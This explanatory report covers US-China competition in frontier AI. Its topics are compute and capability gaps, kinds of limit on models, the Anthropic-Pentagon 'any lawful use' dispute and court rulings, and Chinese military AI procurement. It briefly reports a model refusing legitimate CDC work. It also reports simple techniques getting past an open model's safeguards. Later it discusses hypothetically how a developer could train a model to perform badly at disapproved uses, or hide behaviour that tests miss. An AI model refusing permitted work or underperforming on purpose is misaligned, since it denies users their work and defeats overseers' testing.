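# US-China competition in frontier AI and how technology companies help set its limits

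## The competitors and the kinds of limit in dispute

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and in both, companies rather than state laboratories build the most capable systems. Both governments want those systems for their economies and armed forces, and each fears what the other could do with them. This has led to a long-running dispute over limits on what AI models may do, who may have them, and how fast companies may build stronger ones. The companies are a party to this dispute as well as its subject, because they can set some limits without waiting for any government.

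Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and search a computer network for weaknesses. A model that leads in April may be well behind by December.

Training a frontier model and running it for customers both take compute, or processing power, which analysts count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Chips vary widely in speed, so a common unit is the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to this unit by dividing their peak operations per second by the H100's. This is a rough guide, because memory, networking and software determine how much of the peak speed a user gets.

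Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines a model as having open weights when its developer releases those numbers for anyone to download and run. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The difference matters for every limit discussed below, because people who download a model can alter it, and the developer cannot monitor them or switch the model off. An open-source release would also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the formal open-source definition requires.

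### Model developers, chip makers and cloud providers

The main American model developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama and Muse) and xAI (Grok), now part of SpaceX. Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan), Moonshot (Kimi), ByteDance (Doubao) and Zhipu (GLM), which trades abroad as Z.ai. The Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

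The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish weights. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats this as a contest between two business models. The split is real but incomplete, since Meta has long published weights, OpenAI released an open model in August 2025, and Amazon released one called Ergo on December 1, 2026.

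The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that companies across the US economy already use open Chinese models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee regards the trend as a threat and wants to counter it. It says customers choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that for routine tasks the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less.

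Nvidia is the dominant chip maker, and Huawei is the leading Chinese one. Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies these two gaps and puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The tightest constraint is currently high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI, an industry research group, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

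Chinese companies other than Huawei are also trying to compete with Nvidia. Iluvatar CoreX has reported that its Tiangai 300 chip outperforms Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, but these are the company's own benchmark results, and the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) also discusses T-Head, Alibaba's chip business.

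Cloud providers own or lease the data centers, rent out compute and host other companies' models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are among the leaders in China. Several companies have more than one role. Google develops models, designs its own chips and rents out compute, and Huawei does much the same, so a single rule can affect three parts of either company's business.

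### How far apart the two countries are

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 vary partly because they measure different things. Some measure the time between models and go as low as about three months, while others compare hardware and go as high as a factor of fourteen.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) is the source of the three-month figure. It uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days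 behind.

This compares open models with closed ones, but it works as a rough comparison of China and the United States because the leading closed models are American and the leading open one is Chinese. The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

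Estimates of the gap between open and closed models are usually longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of hacking and defensive skills. The best open model on the index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had by then reached 171. They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

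The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's figure differs from Epoch's partly because AISI measures the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from the day of the study. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting from its release would put it four to five months behind its American equivalents.

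Results for individual models vary more. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Three months later, however, a South Korean newspaper reported that DeepSeek had taken second place overall in a cybersecurity ranking (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*).

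The cyber gap may not be the larger one. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. By that test, it was about six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking, whereas the cyber gap appears larger in Raschka's and Epoch's figures.

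Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ in large part because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. This is likely because developers can tune a model to a published test, and its questions can leak into training data. Tests also become outdated. The research firm SemiAnalysis, scoring models on benchmarks from the GPT-3.5 period, found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model just 71 days behind the closed frontier at the time. The evidence supports only a rough range of three to seven months on most public measures, and perhaps longer on private ones.

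The gap in hardware is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older type.

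Horinger's total capacity is an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

Comparing the largest sites also overstates the national difference. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That ratio is about seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for the largest sites. Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data centers of every kind in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one. China is ahead in electricity supply, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this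 is the one advantage*, suggest that its building of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. But power is of limited use for AI without chips.

One reason China can be only months behind with a seventh of the compute is that benchmarks test a single finished model. They don't measure how many copies a company can run or how many experiments it can try before the next model, both of which depend heavily on compute. Another reason is that methods spread through publications and open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. How much distillation has helped China catch up is disputed.

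### Four kinds of limit

People who call for "limits on AI" may mean restrictions on use, release, access or pace. These are worth distinguishing because different actors can impose them.

A **use** limit restricts what a model may do. For example, a developer may forbid customers to write attack software with its model, and train the model to refuse. Companies set most such limits today. A government can add its own by law or by orders to its armed forces, and two governments can agree on rules for both their militaries. Some limits are enforced better than others. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu.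 However, NIST had similarly found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed help with developing cyberattacks.

A **release** limit governs whether a developer publishes a model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A government can also forbid publication. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's survey of open models.

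An **access** limit determines who may have a model or the chips used to train and run it. The best-known example is US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic set an access limit in addition to a release limit when it chose which defenders received Mythos Preview. Companies can set access limits for their own customers, but only a government can stop all the companies under its law from selling.

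A **pace** limit slows the building of stronger models, for instance by capping the compute that a single training run may use. This is the hardest kind to impose alone. If a company pauses, its domestic rivals may overtake it, and if a government makes all its companies pause, foreign companies may overtake them. If the American lead is really three to seven months, a unilateral American pause of that length could erase it. The two governments could avoid this by acting together, provided each could tell that the other was complying.

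Open weights complicate all four. Once a model is public, no company or government can recall it, and anyone with the skill can train away its refusals. One developer's decision to publish can therefore undo another's decision to hold back. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with comparable skill at building attacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders some extra months, which they used, but Zhipu's release ended that period.

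### Why companies matter more than they did for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for two rival powers limiting a dangerous technology. Private contractors ran many of the American plants, but the state paid for the work, owned the warheads and controlled the fissile material. Washington and Moscow each owned the missiles they negotiated over.

Companies own frontier AI models and build them mainly to sell. A rule that keeps a model off the market costs its developer revenue and may send its customers to a foreign competitor. Nuclear warheads had no civilian market, so limits on them caused no such losses. Nuclear technology was used commercially in power stations, but inspectors could look for the extra steps, such as further uranium enrichment, needed to make bomb material rather than reactor fuel.

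AI has no such clear dividing line because frontier models are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. A model that can find a browser flaw for an engineer to repair can also find it for an attacker. Fasano and colleagues concede that even GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. Armed forces can buy or download much the same model as a bank, so a limit aimed at one easily affects the other.

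Finally, much of the expertise is inside the firms. Governments have begun to build their own, and AISI has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in mid-September, weeks after the weights became available for anyone to download. Outsiders know even less about hardware. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, partly because several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and so publish little about what they own.

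## How US companies supply the military and on what terms

The US armed forces buy access to frontier models, often through a defense contractor or a cloud provider, rather than training their own. Companies developed these models mainly for commercial customers. The developers therefore set the first limits on military use. Most have loosened those limits since 2018. Anthropic kept two of them and has spent much of 2026 in court as a result.

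### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work quickly. An early task was to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project, and some resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

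Google's refusal changed what Google sold, but Maven continued with other suppliers and the military still got the capability. According to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, US forces in the Persian Gulf now use the Maven Smart System, with help from the data-analysis company Palantir, to recognize targets faster.

Companies later dropped other restrictions. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The revised policy removed that phrase but still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share democratic values.

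That summer, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed agreements with four frontier developers: OpenAI in June, then Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, but a company could receive much less.

### The path of a use limit into a classified network

Companies and armed forces rarely publish the details of their arrangements. Anthropic's are the best documented because its lawsuits put them on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on largely undisputed evidence to describe how the Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025) obtains and runs Anthropic's model, Claude.

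Companies first set limits on military use in their usage policies. Anthropic wrote a looser version of its policy for military work. By January 2026 this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A company can easily weaken its policy by rewriting it, as OpenAI and Google did. The wording also leaves room for dispute, since lawyers could disagree about how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

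Anthropic's policy binds the military only if a contract includes it. The department has used Claude Gov, a special version of the model, since March 2025, and has accessed it through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's policy, so its limits reach military users through at least one intermediary. The government can refuse the clause during contract negotiations, and Anthropic can object to a violation only if it learns of it.

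Technical safeguards could in principle prevent misuse that a contract does not. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and this training stays with a model wherever it runs. However, a model works from a prompt and some files, which usually contain little information about the operation behind them. If an analyst asks it to match names across two databases, the request may look the same whether it belongs to a lawful investigation of ten suspects or is one small part of a program that tracks millions of people.

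Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A developer that wants to avoid such problems in military use has a reason to train the government version to refuse less often.

A developer can do almost no monitoring of its model on a classified network. On the commercial version of Claude, software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and it cannot change a model or switch it off after the department has installed it. The California court described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means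 of enforcing. Only the department's staff, its cleared contractors and any government overseers with access can see what Claude does on these networks.

Anthropic therefore has most of its influence when it signs a contract and when it supplies a new model. An installed Claude model does not change, and upgrading it means replacing it with a newly trained one. Even then, cloud providers and the department test the new model before they approve it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

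### The January 2026 memorandum and Directive 3000.09

The Department of War (2026) set out what it wants from suppliers in a memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. The memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects. One would develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification.

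Much of the memorandum is about speed. It directs officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

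It requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and it gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot object to a lawful use on the grounds that it is unsafe or wrong. In practice, the department's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and the clause permits any practice that no law addresses.

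The main remaining rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

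The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", though it is often described as requiring one. It does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each strike or define what level of judgment counts as appropriate. Because it covers weapons, a language model that only ranks targets for an officer to approve may fall outside its review process.

This gap matters because models already do such work. According to court filings from June 2026, the military used a government version of xAI's Grok within the Maven Smart System during operations against Iran. The department's chief AI officer said the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. That rate alone doesn't show that human review was careless, since many officers can work in parallel. But requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't guarantee that person much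 time to think.

The public text of the January memorandum does not mention or repeal Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, not statute, so the department can change it without Congress, even if a supplier is relying on it to keep its model out of autonomous weapons. The memorandum also orders officials to align existing AI guidance with its aims, and the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements is, as written, broad enough to cover the directive's reviews.

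### How Anthropic and the department fell out

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

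Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, its main argument was that the law had not kept up with AI. AI can combine scattered information about millions of people in ways lawmakers did not foresee, so a program could be lawful and still be an abuse in Anthropic's view. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

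Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 to early March 2026. Michael later said that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The department saw this as a private company approving military operations. The California court treated it as an offer to be flexible about the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

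Distrust also grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and nobody has identified anything Anthropic did to interfere with it.

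Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude endangers the military, while using the Act would imply that the military cannot do without it.

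Amodei refused on February 26. In the same statement, he offered to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and compute to Anthropic.

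The formal letters that arrived on March 4 were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. The department then ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Michael made the official case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the clause, its ability to change the model and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4 he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In April, government agencies began working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from the public. Press reports said the National Security Agency was among those using it. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage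 its own products.

### The two court rulings

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rests on Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces and the other on Section 4713 of the law on public contracts. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems. A district court can review a designation under Section 3252, but only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one under Section 4713.

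The district court in California provisionally blocked the first designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. The court read this as aimed at covert acts and found that openly refusing a contract term was not one. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

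The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it could do neither, and in a second declaration a week later Michael discussed only the risk from future updates. The court replied that the department decides when to install a new model and tests it first, and that many other suppliers of defense software could hide something in an update. But the court rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

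The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. The department reaffirmed the designation in June, and a three-judge panel upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

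Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that each new version of Claude carries whatever behavior Anthropic trained into it, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

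Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive. On her reading, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions. Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that it took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

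| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, as the court read the law | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Government's reason, as the court saw it | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

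The two rulings are legally compatible because they rest on different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted, and the California court's explanation fits the timeline better. The department had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. However, the dispute became public around the time the department made the clause a condition of every contract, so the timing does not fully distinguish between the two motives.

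The second designation has effects beyond its legal scope. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping is the cautious choice for a company with one military contract and many civilian ones, and Anthropic would lose sales that the designation does not forbid. Before the first court order, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they all stood.

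On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

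### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed a contract with the department on the evening of February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. It then published part of the text. The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that prohibits the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

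OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but their limit on weapons follows existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09, so it loosens if the department relaxes its policy. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply whatever the law allowed. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

OpenAI argued that its protection comes mainly from technology. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic's firmer wording came with no way to check whether anyone obeyed it. But outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI's system works on a classified network, or what would happen if it blocked a use the department considered lawful.

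Less is public about the terms for Google and xAI. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and ChatGPT and Grok followed. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described plans to use Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. The January memorandum requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so Google and xAI have presumably accepted it. There is no sign that either obtained an exception like the ones Anthropic sought.

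Some of their employees disagree with that choice. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employee pressure changed Google's policy in 2018, when one company supplied the software and had few commercial reasons to keep doing so. In 2026 four companies compete for the same work, and any one that withdraws can expect the others to replace it.

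### Who should decide which military uses are acceptable

The government bases its argument on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and military officers answer to both, whereas nobody elected the executives of an AI company. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, commanders would have to track several companies' rules and might discover during an operation that one applied. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the department needs certainty from a supplier on which its missions depend.

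The argument from accountability is strong against letting a supplier approve operations one by one. It is weaker against a fixed restriction that both sides know about before they sign, because the department can plan around it or buy from someone else. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The argument does not explain why the government should also keep the company out of other contractors' work.

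The argument also depends on the law reflecting what elected representatives have decided, which is doubtful for surveillance. US agencies can buy some kinds of location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and Congress has never voted on what AI may do with such data. In cases like this, "any lawful use" means anything not yet prohibited. Congress could settle the question by passing a law, which would also bind every supplier.

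The companies make two separate claims, the first of which is about safety. The developer has trained and tested the model and knows many of the ways it fails, so its warning that the model cannot yet choose targets reliably is worth hearing. The military can run its own tests to check that warning, and the objection should weaken as models improve. A restriction based on this objection ought to specify a test the model could pass to have the restriction lifted.

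The other claim is that a supplier may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong. Businesses generally have that freedom, and it does not depend on technical knowledge. But it gives Anthropic no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate. Anthropic's decision to permit offensive cyber operations but forbid mass surveillance of Americans reflects its values as much as any engineering finding. Refusal is easier to defend when the military has other suppliers, as it did here. If only one company could provide a vital capability, its refusal would come much closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to.

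The D.C. Circuit's point about control is hard to answer because a developer decides how each new model behaves, and no one can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden behavior. A developer that disapproves of a use could train the next version to perform badly at it. Tests would catch crude changes but could miss a subtle one that appeared only in rare conditions.

Even so, other AI suppliers pose the same risk. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If anything, a company that runs its models in its own cloud with its own safety software, as OpenAI says it does, has more day-to-day control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. An "any lawful use" clause does not remove the risk either, since a company could sign it and still alter the model. The government's lawyers made this point when they argued that the department's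 concern held "regardless" of its contractual rights.

More directly, the department can keep an old model running until the new one passes its tests, or keep contracts with several developers so that it can switch. It could also run open-weight models, which their developers cannot alter after release, although the best of those are Chinese and the American ones are further behind. All of these options take time or give up some performance, which conflicts with the January memorandum's requirement for the newest models within 30 days.

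If the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers will have to consider it. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Anthropic ran into trouble over restrictions it had written down, explained and offered to negotiate. A developer with similar doubts could now say nothing and train a few more refusals into its next model, and the department would know less about what it was buying.

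## How Chinese companies serve the military and whether they can refuse

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also look to civilian organizations for frontier AI. The policy behind this, military-civil fusion, aims to make civilian technology and companies serve military needs, and vice versa. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current name in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made the policy a central part of his defense program. Officials now use the term less often in public, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) argues that the policy's goals have not changed.

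### From a published request to a contract

Much of military-civil fusion looks like ordinary government purchasing. A PLA unit that wants a system publishes a request for proposals. Companies, universities and state defense groups bid, and the unit publishes an award notice that names the winner and usually the price. One PLA procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

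In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. PLA units asked for software to detect American ships and submarines, tools to make deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They were especially interested in software that helps officers make decisions, partly because the PLA sees weaknesses in its own officer corps. The requests are surprisingly explicit about sensitive needs, probably because the PLA wanted to reach commercial vendors that had never worked with it.

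Companies have financial reasons to bid. A public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organizations that bid for AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, of which 1,560 won at least one. With so many bidders, the PLA probably has little need to force anyone to do this work.

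### Who wins the contracts

The study by McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the most detailed public account of these suppliers. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They then sorted the 338 organizations with at least two contracts by what each discloses about its ownership.

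| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The number of contracts that state-owned enterprises won is an estimate based on their average contract value and the share of notices without a price. On these figures, companies reporting no state ownership won nearly half of the contracts, but state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money.

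The state groups supply the larger systems. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, together won 114. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

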